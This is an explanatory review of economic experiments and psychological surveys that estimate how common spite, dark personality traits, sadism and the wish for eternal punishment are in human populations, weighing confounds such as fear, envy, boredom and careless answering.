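People give up nothing by telling a pollster that violence is justified, and in the games between groups, players who helped their own side could harm their opponents at no extra cost. Since the late 1990s, economists have run experiments in which people can destroy a stranger's earnings, usually by giving up some of their own. The stranger is normally anonymous and belongs to no particular group, so most of these experiments measure ill will toward people in general rather than toward outsiders.

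People who destroy a stranger's money may do it out of spite, purely to leave the stranger worse off, but they may also want to remove an advantage they envy, avenge an injury, strike first out of fear, finish ahead, or punish cheating. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a study in which people paid to reduce the earnings of others who had used AI language models to complete a task. Those who paid seem to have been objecting to a shortcut rather than enjoying the harm.

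The table shows four invented situations in which one person, the chooser, can pay $1 to destroy $5 of someone else's money. Spite alone would make this worthwhile for anyone who gives the other person an altruism weight below −0.2.

| Situation | Chooser and other person before | After | Possible motives besides spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other person is richer | $6 and $12 | $5 and $7 | Envy, fairness |
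| Equal incomes, and each can destroy | $10 and $10 | $9 and $5 | Fear, finishing ahead |
| Equal incomes, and only the chooser can destroy | $10 and $10 | $9 and $5 | Finishing ahead |
| The chooser is richer, and only the chooser can destroy | $20 and $10 | $19 and $5 | Widening the lead |

The last situation isolates spite best, because the chooser is already ahead and has nothing to envy or fear. Someone who wants the widest possible lead would still destroy the money, but that person is also spiteful under the altruism formula, because caring about one's own money minus the other person's is the same as giving the other person a weight of −1.

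The price of destroying money also affects how common spite appears. If destruction is free, people with a weight of exactly zero have no reason to hold back and may do it on a whim, which makes spite look more common than it is. If it costs 20 cents per dollar destroyed, people with a weight of −0.05 will leave the money alone, so their milder spite won't show up.

### Burning undeserved money

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) introduced the "money-burning" game. The 116 participants, mostly students at Warwick University, played in groups of four and earned money by betting. Two players in each group received larger stakes and then a gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everybody knew this. The favoured players ended up with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each player could then anonymously destroy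 the others' money at a price that varied by session from 2 to 25 pence per pound.

About 62.5 percent of the players burned money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Confusion explains little of this. Among players who had heard an extra explanation and whose questionnaires suggested they understood the game, 58 percent still burned money. More than a quarter of players ended up with a negative balance, which the experimenters raised to zero, so anyone who expected this could burn money for free. But players who burned money were no more likely to end up with a negative balance than players who didn't.

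The price had no detectable effect on how many people burned others' money, but the amount burned fell from about £5.60 per player at prices of up to 10 pence to about £3.15 at 25 pence.

Much of the burning was a response to inequality. Most players burned richer opponents at least as heavily as poorer ones, and players who had received no gift were especially keen to destroy gifts, more so than money others had won by betting. But many favoured players also burned money, which inequality can't explain. About 15 percent of those who did burned the disadvantaged players at least as heavily as they burned the other favoured player. Zizzo and Oswald think that favoured players expected attacks and retaliated in advance. One wrote that he burned the others first because he knew they were going to "fry" him.

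In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed the practical reason to retaliate in advance. After everyone had decided, the experimenter carried out the choices of only one randomly selected player, so that player could lose nothing to the others. Almost half of the players still burned other players' money. This makes inequality the most likely main motive, since three in four burned richer players' money at least as heavily as poorer players' money.

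### Destroying money when incomes are equal

Abbink and Sadrieh designed the "joy of destruction" game in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008) so that players would have no inequality to correct. Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands worked in fixed pairs and earned money each round by rating magazine advertisements. The amount of work varied at random, so both students in a pair could expect to earn the same. Each could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's pay per round for free.

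In the open version, students could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed, and they destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions. In the hidden version, each student could also lose up to €1.60 by chance, so victims could rarely be sure whether their partner was responsible. Students destroyed money in 39.4 percent of those decisions. Students who had reason to think they had earned less than their partner were no more destructive than the rest, which is evidence against envy as the motive.

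These are shares of decisions, not of people. A rate of 40 percent could mean that four students in ten always destroyed money, or that every student did so in four rounds out of ten.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the low rate in the open version to fear of retaliation. Shame seems to matter as well. Jeon and Mago describe a later experiment by Abbink and Herrmann (2011). It had only one round, so nobody could retaliate, and destroying a dollar cost 20 cents. Ten percent of participants destroyed money when they had to do it openly, and 25.8 percent did when the loss could have been due to chance.

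Among those who destroyed money, 56.3 percent in the hidden version and 85.7 percent in the open version expected their partner to do the same. People who destroyed money without expecting an attack therefore made up about 11 percent of all participants in the hidden version (25.8 percent × 0.437) and 1.4 percent in the open one. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because people who have just harmed a stranger have a reason to claim that they expected the stranger to harm them.

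Researchers can also remove the fear of being attacked by letting only one player do harm. In the "first-strike" game by Abbink and de Haan, a player can pay to wipe out the other's accumulated earnings and leave them unable to strike back. When both players could strike, 77.8 percent of the games ended in destruction, but when only one could, nobody struck. In a simpler version by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the players struck when both could, and 4 percent did when only one could. Most of those who had attacked out of fear chose to defend themselves instead when they had that option.

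Studies of other one-sided games have found more spite. Kessler and colleagues reported that 15.5 percent of players destroyed money, and Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago (2026) found that about 11 percent did so among more than 400 Americans online. Destroying money was free in the American study, and it did less damage than a first strike. Some people may be willing to harm a stranger slightly when it is free but unwilling to pay to ruin a stranger.

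*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study, with over 10,000 participants, including nationally representative samples of adults. Participants could destroy other people's money at a cost to themselves. According to Jeon and Mago, the share who did so rose from roughly 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to them. The share fell sharply when others could observe the choice or when group members had to justify it to one another.

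### What the averages hide

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, participants reduced someone's income in about 30 percent of decisions. The rate was 34 percent in joy-of-destruction games, 23 percent in money-burning games and 60 percent in "vendetta" games, in which players take turns stealing from each other. Many of the experiments gave participants a reason to be envious, afraid or angry, so the average does not mean that 30 percent of people are spiteful.

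Selective publication doesn't seem to have inflated these rates. In joy-of-destruction games, participants destroyed money in about 30 percent of decisions in published experiments and 42 percent in unpublished ones.

Whether the victim was an outsider made little difference overall. Participants destroyed money in 30 percent of decisions about out-group members and 28 percent of decisions about members of their own group. When Karakostas and colleagues looked only at joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, they found some evidence that participants harmed outsiders more, but it was weak after they adjusted for differences between the studies.

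Many laboratory groups are artificial, and the effect can be larger with real ones. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in eastern Slovakia, where adolescents could destroy the money of either a fellow Slovak or a member of the Roma minority. Adolescents who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim was Roma rather than a fellow Slovak. Those whose peers did not destroy money treated the two groups almost equally. Many of these adolescents were apparently willing to harm Roma, but only after someone else had done so.

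### Punishing generous people

Some people pay to harm a person who has just helped them. Researchers discovered this in public goods games, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared pool. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool gives each of them 0.4 tokens. A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Many punish players who kept their tokens, which can persuade them to contribute more. But some punish players who contributed generously, which is called antisocial punishment.

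Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with comparable participants in 16 cities. In some cities people punished only those who had contributed little, but in others they punished generous contributors just as much. According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, groups quickly learned to cooperate in cities including Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, but substantial numbers of students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens punished people more generous than themselves. In some places this was so common that allowing punishment no longer increased cooperation.

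Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Vollan and Pröpper explain in *Self governance under weak rule of law* that Herrmann's team measured the civic norms by asking how people felt about evading taxes, dodging fares and claiming benefits they were not entitled to. The economist Herbert Gintis linked the pattern to democracy, because six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also rank highly for civil liberties and political rights. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China has few such liberties but little antisocial punishment. With only 16 groups, mostly of students, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

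The punishment also doesn't have to be spiteful. A player who lost money in an earlier round may suspect the generous players of having punished him and want revenge, and others may want to finish ahead. Karakostas and colleagues left out experiments with a single stage of punishment because researchers often can't tell what a punisher hopes to gain. The 16-city study is good evidence that societies differ in how often people harm those who help them, but it doesn't show how many people are spiteful.

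### Scarcity in Namibia

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, had livestock herders in southern Namibia play a joy-of-destruction game. The herders came from two areas with similar cultures and politics, but one has much poorer grazing for geological reasons. According to Jeon and Mago, 40 percent of the herders from the poorer land paid to reduce another person's income, compared with 23.3 percent of those from the richer land.

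Herders in the two areas were about equally likely to expect the other person to destroy their money. Among those who expected it, 93 percent on the poorer land and 69 percent on the richer land destroyed money themselves. Among those who did not, 22 percent and 7 percent did. These figures match the overall rates only if about a quarter of the herders in each area expected to have their money destroyed, so the difference between the areas came from how herders acted on the same expectations. Those who destroyed money without expecting the other person to do so made up about 16 percent of participants from the poorer land and 5 percent of those from the richer land.

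Prediger and colleagues conclude that long exposure to scarcity makes people more antisocial. Their evidence is better than most because the difference in grazing was caused by geology, not by the herders. But the researchers compared only two areas, which may differ in other ways that affect how neighbours treat one another.

Scarcity made people hostile only in some situations. In an earlier version of the study, Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can gain a lot together, and turn spiteful when they have nothing to gain and fear falling behind. The same person can evidently do both, since 16 percent of the herders who destroyed money had also contributed more than the median in a public goods game.

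### Boredom and the wish to please

People in these experiments may destroy money because they have nothing else to do. A student who finds a single button on the screen may press it just to see what happens. Jeon and Mago report that Müller and colleagues greatly reduced destruction by giving participants another activity alongside the game. People with a strong wish to harm others would not be so easily distracted. Destruction fell almost to zero when the experimenters described the money as the group's common property.

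Boredom can't explain all of the destruction, though. Abbink and Sadrieh's students had a long, tedious task to do, and they still destroyed money in almost 40 percent of hidden decisions. Karakostas and colleagues concede that some participants may just want to do something, but argue that this can't explain why people destroy more in the same game under some conditions than others. They also cite an experiment by Sadrieh and Schröder that tried to control for this desire to act and still found antisocial behaviour.

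Participants might also think that the experimenter wants them to destroy money. Tobias Vorlaufer, Björn Vollan's fellow researcher in Namibia, varied what 480 villagers had to reveal. When they had to tell the experimenter their decision in person, 15.8 percent destroyed money. When the experimenter could identify them but the other participants could not, 29.8 percent did, and when nobody could, 19.4 percent did. If people destroyed money to please the experimenter, they should have done so most often face to face, but that was when they did so least. Nor did they do so most often when nobody could identify them, as we would expect if they wanted to do harm in secret.

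Some participants may also choose carelessly. If 5 percent of them pick at random between destroying money and leaving it alone, the formula for careless responding lowers the rate of open destruction in the study by Bauer and colleagues from 4 percent to about 1.6 percent, and the rate when people could hide in a group from 13 percent to about 11 percent. Carelessness could therefore explain more than half of the open destruction but very little of the increase when people could hide.

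### A plausible range

The best estimates come from studies of people who had no reason to fear or envy the stranger they could harm. When they were clearly responsible for the harm, usually between 0 and 5 percent paid to do it. When chance or a group could hide their responsibility, about 10 to 15 percent did. The share is probably higher in some very poor communities and lower wherever people have something else they would rather do. The 10 to 15 percent figure is close to the 12 percent of people whom tests of social value orientation classify as competitive, although some of those people may only be trying to win.

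Secrecy seems to matter more than price within the range that researchers have tested. In experiments that compared the two conditions directly, hiding who did the damage led to two to five times as much destruction. Across the studies that Karakostas and colleagues combined, people destroyed money in 34 percent of decisions when doing so was free and 28 percent when they had to pay. But the price was almost always much lower than the damage, often 25 cents or less per dollar destroyed. Few experiments have asked people to give up as much as they destroy, so it is unclear how many would pay a substantial amount to harm a stranger.

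## How common callous and sadistic personalities are

A single decision to destroy a stranger's money can't show whether someone is generally cruel, so psychologists also ask people about their usual habits and feelings. They use the term "dark traits" for lasting tendencies to disregard other people's welfare or enjoy their pain.

### Four traits and what they share

Most of the research concerns four traits. Psychopathy combines callousness (a lack of guilt and of emotional response to other people's distress) with lying, manipulation and often impulsive or criminal behaviour. Sadism, which has no sexual meaning in this research, is enjoying other people's suffering, whether by causing it or just by watching. Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* also describes it as including a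 belief that the ends justify the means. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, usually with a feeling of deserving more than others.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the rest. In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all of them share a single underlying tendency, which they called the Dark Factor, or D. D is the tendency to pursue one's own gain while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. They borrowed the idea from intelligence research, where psychologists use a general factor called g to explain why people who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others.

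Moshagen and his co-authors tested the idea with 93 questions from scales for nine dark traits. They used a statistical model in which each answer has three sources:

answer = λ·D + γ·T + e

Here D is the person's general level of darkness, T is what is specific to the trait the question was written to measure, and e is everything else. If all the quantities have the same spread, λ² is the share of the variation in answers that D accounts for. For a question with a λ of 0.5, that share is a quarter. If the dark traits had nothing in common, every λ would be close to zero.

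In a larger study, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, 2019) fitted the model to 118 questions answered by 77,218 visitors to their website. The average λ was 0.52, and D accounted for 78 percent of the variation that the questions shared. Among the psychopathy questions, D accounted for 92 percent, leaving almost nothing for psychopathy to explain separately. The factor looks this strong partly because the researchers had already dropped questions that were only weakly related to it. A common factor also doesn't prove that the traits have a single cause.

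The researchers then chose the best 70, 35 and 16 questions to make three questionnaires. In the shortest, the D16, people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and half the statements are worded so that agreement indicates kindness. When 77 people answered the questions again about a month later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.95, according to *Item Response Theory Analysis of the Dark Factor of Personality Scale*. These scores are much more stable over time than scores for moral expansiveness.

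### What D predicts and what it leaves out

Moshagen and colleagues also tested whether D predicts behavior. In one test, participants could skip a tedious letter-counting job if they tossed a coin twice, unobserved, and got two heads. Honest people should report two heads a quarter of the time, so any excess indicates how much cheating there was, though not who cheated. In another test, 537 people divided points worth real money between themselves and a stranger, and could give up some of their own points to leave the stranger with even less. People with high D scores tended to behave worse in both tests. In earlier studies, D had also predicted aggression and a lack of empathy, and people's ranking on it had stayed fairly stable over four years.

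D leaves out much of the impulsiveness associated with psychopathy, because questions on topics such as avoiding danger had little to do with the other dark traits. It also leaves out the outgoing, confident side of narcissism. These missing traits affect what a callous person is likely to achieve, since recklessness may lead to prison, while charm may help someone gain a position of authority.

A bigger problem for estimating hostility is that D combines ignoring harm, accepting it and causing it on purpose. Someone who gives other people an altruism weight of zero can therefore get the same high score as someone who gives them a negative weight. And an unusually sadistic person who is neither greedy nor manipulative may not have an especially high D.

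### How many people are psychopaths

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 people from seven Western countries, none recruited in prisons or clinics. It estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopaths, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 7.9 percent. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent. The combined rate was 1.2 percent in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard clinical instrument, or its short version, and 5.4 percent in those that used other instruments.

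These instruments set very different requirements:

| Method | Who counts as a psychopath |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | Anyone with at least 30 points out of 40, after an interview and a search of their records |
| Levenson self-report scale | Anyone who gives a psychopathic answer, even a mild one, to 8 of 16 questions |
| Other self-report scales | Anyone who scores above 65 or 70, where the average is 50 |
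| Cluster analysis | Anyone whom a computer assigns to a group with a psychopathic pattern of scores |

The psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and three of its 20 items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and a varied criminal record. Each item is worth up to two points, so someone who scores zero on those three needs 30 of the remaining 34 points to qualify as a psychopath. A callous person who has never broken the law will rarely score that high. Hervey Cleckley, an earlier psychiatrist, thought that the essence of psychopathy was shallow emotions behind a normal appearance, and that many psychopaths never commit a crime.

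Scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 have the opposite problem, because their cut-offs nearly determine the answer in advance. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3 percent of the population used to calibrate the scale will score above 70 and 6.7 percent above 65, however callous or kind that population is. Studies using these scales can show that one group is more psychopathic than another, but not how many psychopaths there are.

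Questionnaires with the same purpose may measure different things. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* used two short psychopathy scales because one is closer to callousness and the other to impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Callousness is more relevant to how someone would treat outsiders, and people can be very callous without being impulsive.

The gap between 1.2 and 5.4 percent also depends on whom the researchers tested. Sanz-García and colleagues found a rate of 8.1 percent among university students, 1.9 percent among adults in the community, and an even higher rate than the students' in a few small samples of managers and other employees. Once they adjusted for the type of sample, the difference between instruments fell just short of statistical significance. One of the checklist studies had also excluded men with antisocial personality disorder, who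 are among the most likely to qualify. For the general public, the community rate of 1.9 percent is probably a better guide than 4.5 percent, though its margin of error runs from 0 to 5 percent.

Estimates of how common narcissism is can depend heavily on the definition, even when the data are the same. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2 percent had narcissistic personality disorder if the diagnosis required at least five of nine symptoms and only one of those had to cause distress or impairment. The rate was 1.0 percent if every symptom had to do so. *What is malevolence?*, a 2024 essay on dark traits and the long-term future, observes that narcissists whose symptoms cause them no distress or impairment may be more worrying, and both definitions exclude them.

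Psychopathy also seems to be a matter of degree. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* describes a growing body of research that treats it as an extreme version of normal personality. A rate of 2 percent is therefore a rough estimate of how many people are extreme by clinical standards, and many more must be nearly as callous.

### Would they go to hell for it?

The largest public set of D16 answers covers more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. *What is malevolence?* reports how many gave the darker answer to particular statements:

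| What respondents indicated | Strongly | Less strongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would take a punch so that someone they dislike gets two | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| They would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Hurting people would not make them very uncomfortable | 3.6% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| It is not hard for them to see someone suffering | 3.8% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

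These are raw percentages. The essay does not apply the researchers' published weights, which adjust for differences between the respondents and their countries' populations.

Careless responding can't explain most of the 16.7 percent. Someone who picks at random among five answers will agree or strongly agree 40 percent of the time. If 5 percent of respondents did this, the formula for careless responding gives a true rate of (0.167 − 0.05 × 0.4)/0.95, or 15.5 percent. If 10 percent did, the true rate would be 14.1 percent.

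The other answers limit how many people could have clicked at random. A fifth of random clickers would strongly disagree that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, but only 3.6 percent of all respondents did. So at most 18 percent answered at random, and even then about 12 percent would sincerely want to make some people suffer. This check doesn't catch people who joked or agreed with everything. But even if 4 percent of respondents did one or the other and all of them endorsed the statement, the true rate would be about 13 percent.

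Exaggeration is harder to rule out. Many respondents presumably don't believe in hell, so they lose nothing by saying they would go there, and others will read the phrase as a colourful way of saying they hate somebody. The statement about the punch is more concrete. Anyone who would really accept one punch to inflict two gives the victim a weight below −0.5, which is far more spite than most money-burning experiments require. But nobody had to take the punch, so agreeing was an easy way to express dislike, and some people may also enjoy sounding tough.

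Other respondents must have hidden their cruelty. *What is malevolence?* argues that people have more reasons to deny such feelings than to invent them, so the true figures may be higher. Ratings by other people suggest that self-reports miss a lot, but don't show how much. When 266 participants at two German universities had acquaintances rate them, the acquaintances' ratings correlated with the participants' own at 0.46 for callousness but only 0.16 for feeling entitled to exploit others. Even the people closest to someone can't always supply what a questionnaire misses. In a study of 259 couples, women tended to rate their partners as less psychopathic than the men rated themselves, and were least accurate about manipulation.

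### The top 3 percent

More than two million people have taken the Dark Factor questionnaires on the researchers' website. According to *What is malevolence?*, about 3 percent of them average 4 or more out of 5. Someone who chose the moderately dark answer every time would average 4.

Careless answering explains almost none of the high averages, because they require consistently dark answers. A person who clicked at random would average about 3, and would reach 4 on the D16 only about three times in a thousand. A person who agreed with everything would average exactly 3, because half of the statements are reverse-scored.

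Visitors to the site don't have to answer honestly, however. People take the test to learn their score, and some will answer as a villain would, just to see the result. They can have their answers deleted at the end, but not all of them will bother. The visitors also chose to come, often after reading about D in the news. People who suspect that they are unusually dark may be more eager than others to find out, while some of the most callous may not care. The 3 percent could therefore be too high or too low for the general population.

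### Killing bugs for fun

In 2013 Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus reported two experiments on "everyday sadism", or cruelty for pleasure among people who are neither criminals nor patients. In the first, 71 participants chose one of four unpleasant jobs. About 27 percent chose to kill bugs in a converted coffee grinder, another 27 percent chose to help the experimenter kill them, 34 percent chose to clean dirty toilets, and 13 percent chose to endure pain from ice water. The grinder made crunching sounds, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Those who chose to kill the bugs themselves had the highest scores for sadism.

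This doesn't show that 27 percent of people are sadists, because the alternatives were unpleasant and many people kill insects without a second thought. The second experiment is better evidence that some people enjoy cruelty. Participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise, and some had to do a boring task first to earn the chance. Several of the dark traits predicted more aggression when it took no effort, but only sadism predicted a willingness to do the boring task.

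Later research supports the link between sadism scores and cruelty. David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian (2019) ran eight studies with 2,255 participants and found that people with higher sadism scores were more aggressive toward innocent people as well as toward people who had provoked them. They also enjoyed the aggression more, but only if they thought the victim had suffered. Afterwards, they tended to feel worse.

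Boredom can make people crueler, as it does in the money-burning games. In experiments by Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021), nearly a fifth of people who watched a very dull film put maggots into what they believed was a working grinder, while almost nobody did after an interesting one. Those who used the grinder tended to score higher on sadism. A mild taste for cruelty may therefore be fairly common but seldom strong enough for people to act on when they have something more interesting to do.

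These experiments show that sadism questionnaires measure something real, but they can't show how common sadism is, because the share of participants who do harm depends so much on the task.

### Grudges and general malice

Most people who agree that they would like to make "some people" suffer probably have particular people in mind. A woman thinking of the man who abused her and a man thinking of every foreigner in his city can both agree with the statement. The statement's source also suggests that agreement reflects grudges, because it comes from a scale for amorality caused by frustration, which includes resentment, and not from a sadism scale.

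The D16 answers are further evidence that many people combine ordinary sympathy with a wish to hurt someone they hate. Of the respondents, 16.7 percent would like to make some people suffer, but only 11.8 percent deny that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. So at least 4.9 percent of respondents, or 29 percent of those who want some people to suffer, do not deny that discomfort. By the same reasoning, at least 44 percent of those who would take the punch do not deny it.

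The share of people who average 4 or more is a better estimate of how common general malice is, though some of them will be selfish and callous rather than cruel. Even if the website's 3 percent applied to the larger sample, and all of them wanted some people to suffer, they would be less than a fifth of those who want this. An independent German survey, the Socio-Economic Panel, also suggests that revenge is much more common than general malice. In 2021 about 12 percent of its respondents agreed, at least to some extent, that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong.

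Hostility toward a group is different again, because its victims may have done nothing to the person who hates them. It doesn't require a dark personality. About half of the students who contributed in Weisel and Böhm's experiment chose to harm supporters of a far-right party, and far fewer than half of students are sadists by any plausible estimate. Judging by the money-burning experiments, people who harm strangers in general also don't seem to single out outsiders much.

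Dark traits could make group hostility worse. A man who dislikes a minority but can't bear to see anyone suffer may only avoid them, while a callous man with the same prejudice has less to hold him back. Moshagen and colleagues also count the belief that one's own group is entitled to more among the justifying beliefs that are part of D, the common core of dark traits. To separate general malice from group hostility, researchers could ask the same people how they would treat a random stranger, a personal enemy and a member of a group they dislike, since someone with general malice would want to harm all three.

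### Cruel people with sincere beliefs

Callous people can have strong morals, and people with a high D usually believe that they are in the right. Moshagen and Hilbig describe them as harming others through self-interested behaviour that they justify to themselves. The justification may be a passing excuse, such as that the victim was stupid, or an ideology.

*What is malevolence?* uses Stalin as one of its examples. He probably had strong dark traits, yet he repeatedly risked prison and exile for communism. The essay argues against the view that he was an opportunist who would have joined any movement that offered power, because a communist revolution looked far from certain in the early 1900s and he sided with the Bolsheviks when their rivals, the Mensheviks, were stronger. His personality may also have drawn him to communism, which could justify robbery and violence. The evidence is only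 biographical, but it suggests that people who make sacrifices for a cause can still be callous.

Narcissists can deceive themselves about their own goodness. Psychologists call people who need admiration for their kindness communal narcissists, and one scale for the trait includes the statement "I'm the most altruistic person I know." The American cult leader Amy Carlson usually believed she was a deity called Mother God. At least once she broke down in front of her followers and admitted she was an ordinary human, which suggests she was sincere the rest of the time. People like this may do good as long as it brings them admiration, and turn on anyone who doubts them.

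Some moral views attract both callous and caring people. Research cited in the essay finds that people with more psychopathic traits are more willing to accept harming a few people to help many. The effective altruists studied by Law and colleagues are also more willing to accept this, but they care more about outsiders than most people do. Someone's willingness to accept such harm therefore doesn't show whether they find it painful to accept or hardly notice it.

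People who score high on dark traits don't all approve of those traits in themselves. In one study, they disliked the traits less than other people did but still rated them below the midpoint of a likeability scale. Some might give up their cruelty if they could, but others might try to keep it.

People without dark traits can also want others to suffer because of a moral belief. *What is malevolence?* points out that someone can accept retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, on purely intellectual or ideological grounds. A gentle person who could never watch an execution may still believe that a murderer ought to suffer, and may even approve of eternal suffering.

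## How many people endorse extreme suffering as deserved punishment

Believing that the wicked ought to suffer is different from enjoying their pain. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas drew this distinction when he argued that the saints in heaven rejoice in the divine justice behind the torments of the damned, but not in the pain itself.

This moral hostility is harder to recognise than cruelty and may be harder to change. A woman who thinks blasphemers deserve torment can be gentle with her children and generous to strangers, and may score low on every sadism questionnaire. Some people with dark traits wish they were different, but she regards her belief as part of being good, so reflection may only strengthen it. She is safer than a sadist in one respect, because her ill will depends on what she thinks someone has done. If she learned a prisoner was innocent, she would want him freed.

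Strict retributivists would make wrongdoers suffer even if nobody benefited. Immanuel Kant held that a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons, even though nobody would be left to protect or deter. Few people go that far, but psychologists have found that most people's views about punishment are at least partly retributive.

Most retributivists also believe that a punishment must be proportionate to the crime, which rules out eternal punishment for anything a human being can do. Suppose a man responsible for the Holocaust deserved 80 years of suffering for each of its six million Jewish victims. His sentence would still end after 480 million years. Some Christian theologians have replied that a sin against an infinite God is infinitely bad, but that reasoning doesn't apply to crimes against other people. Someone who wants human beings to punish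 each other forever therefore rejects a limit that most retributivists accept.

### Creating hell if it doesn't exist

Pew Research Center found that 62 percent of American adults believe in hell. Reece (2023) points out in *Eternal outgroups* that many beliefs about the afterlife divide people forever into those who belong and those who are shut out. But someone can believe that God punishes sinners without wanting people to do it for him, and most Christians and Muslims would consider a man-made hell blasphemous.

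*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay published in February 2026, reports a survey that asked 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia whether they wanted eternal punishment. Respondents were recruited through Prolific and Positly, two websites that pay people to take part in research, and rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One said "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it" in order "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another called for a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and the third said that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

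To be included in the main count, respondents who agreed also had to choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain. The question had 11 possible answers, including "not at all", "hours" and "millions of years". They also had to say that at least 1 percent of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever. That is about 80 million people, so the count leaves out anyone who thinks only a few thousand murderers and tyrants deserve it.

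| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system of eternal, unbearable pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

In an earlier summary, the researchers gave 16 to 19 percent for China and 10 to 14 percent for the United States, which seems to conflict with the table. The earlier ranges probably covered one country's results on several statements, while each range in the table covers several countries' results on one statement. China's earlier range fits the table if China had the lowest rate in its group of three countries on every statement.

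The table covers 1,084 people, about a third of those who took the survey. The researchers dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering less than honestly or gave an impossible age. They also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and dropped anyone whose answers for that share and the share deserving eternal pain added up to more than 110 percent.

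If the 1,084 people were spread evenly over the six countries, each rate would come from about 180 people. The 95 percent margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way for a rate of 12 percent, and about 6 points for a rate of 22 percent. Pakistan's margin must be wider, because only 13 percent of its respondents met the conditions. If the researchers recruited equal numbers in every country, about 67 Pakistanis remained. Their rate on the hell statement was 10.5 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, so Pakistan may not differ from China.

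### Noise and misunderstanding

One reader noticed an absurd result in the supplementary data: a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserves eternal, unbearable pain. The researchers replied that this came from the unfiltered sample, which clearly included many people who weren't paying attention. If no sincere respondent gave such a high figure, about 60 percent of the Chinese respondents must have moved the slider at random. In the filtered sample, the top quarter of Chinese respondents gave 10 percent or more. The reader answered that the Chinese data was probably still noisier than the British and American data.

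But random answers can't explain much of the main result. Someone who answered at random would agree with the hell statement three times in seven, choose "forever" one time in 11, and nearly always give at least 1 percent. They would give all three answers about 4 percent of the time. Even if 30 percent of the filtered Chinese sample answered at random, which is about the highest share consistent with the sample's slider answers, they would add only about one percentage point to China's rate. The researchers also report that the rates stayed roughly the same when they put back everyone they had excluded.

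People who tend to agree with whatever they read are a bigger problem, because agreeing with any of the three statements counts as wanting eternal punishment. In the British and American samples, 18 to 20 percent agreed with the hell statement, regardless of whether they met the other two conditions, compared with 51 to 57 percent in the other four countries. Half of the Pakistani sample agreed, but only a quarter agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. The researchers attribute much of this drop to inconsistent answers, but some of the people excluded may have been consistent, since someone who wants hell for only one person in a thousand would presumably have left the slider at zero.

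Other answers do look contradictory. More than half of all respondents said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, but no more than 43 percent in any country chose "forever" for the most evil people. So at least 7 percent of the whole sample must have said both that millions of people deserve endless pain and that even the worst people should not endure it that long. Perhaps some of them meant that people deserve such pain but nobody should inflict it.

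The researchers suspect that many respondents read quickly and used the statements to express disapproval of evil people. Translation may have further distorted the answers in some countries, although professional translators worked on the survey. People will respond differently to a word for "evil" that suggests demons than to one that suggests bad behaviour.

Comparisons between countries are weaker still. British and American respondents were recruited through Prolific, and everyone else in the six-country comparison through Positly, so the higher rates in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey may partly be due to the difference in recruitment site. The two sites attract different people even within one country. Among Americans, 39 percent of the Prolific sample were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent of a Positly sample. The Positly figure was much closer to the one in representative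 surveys.

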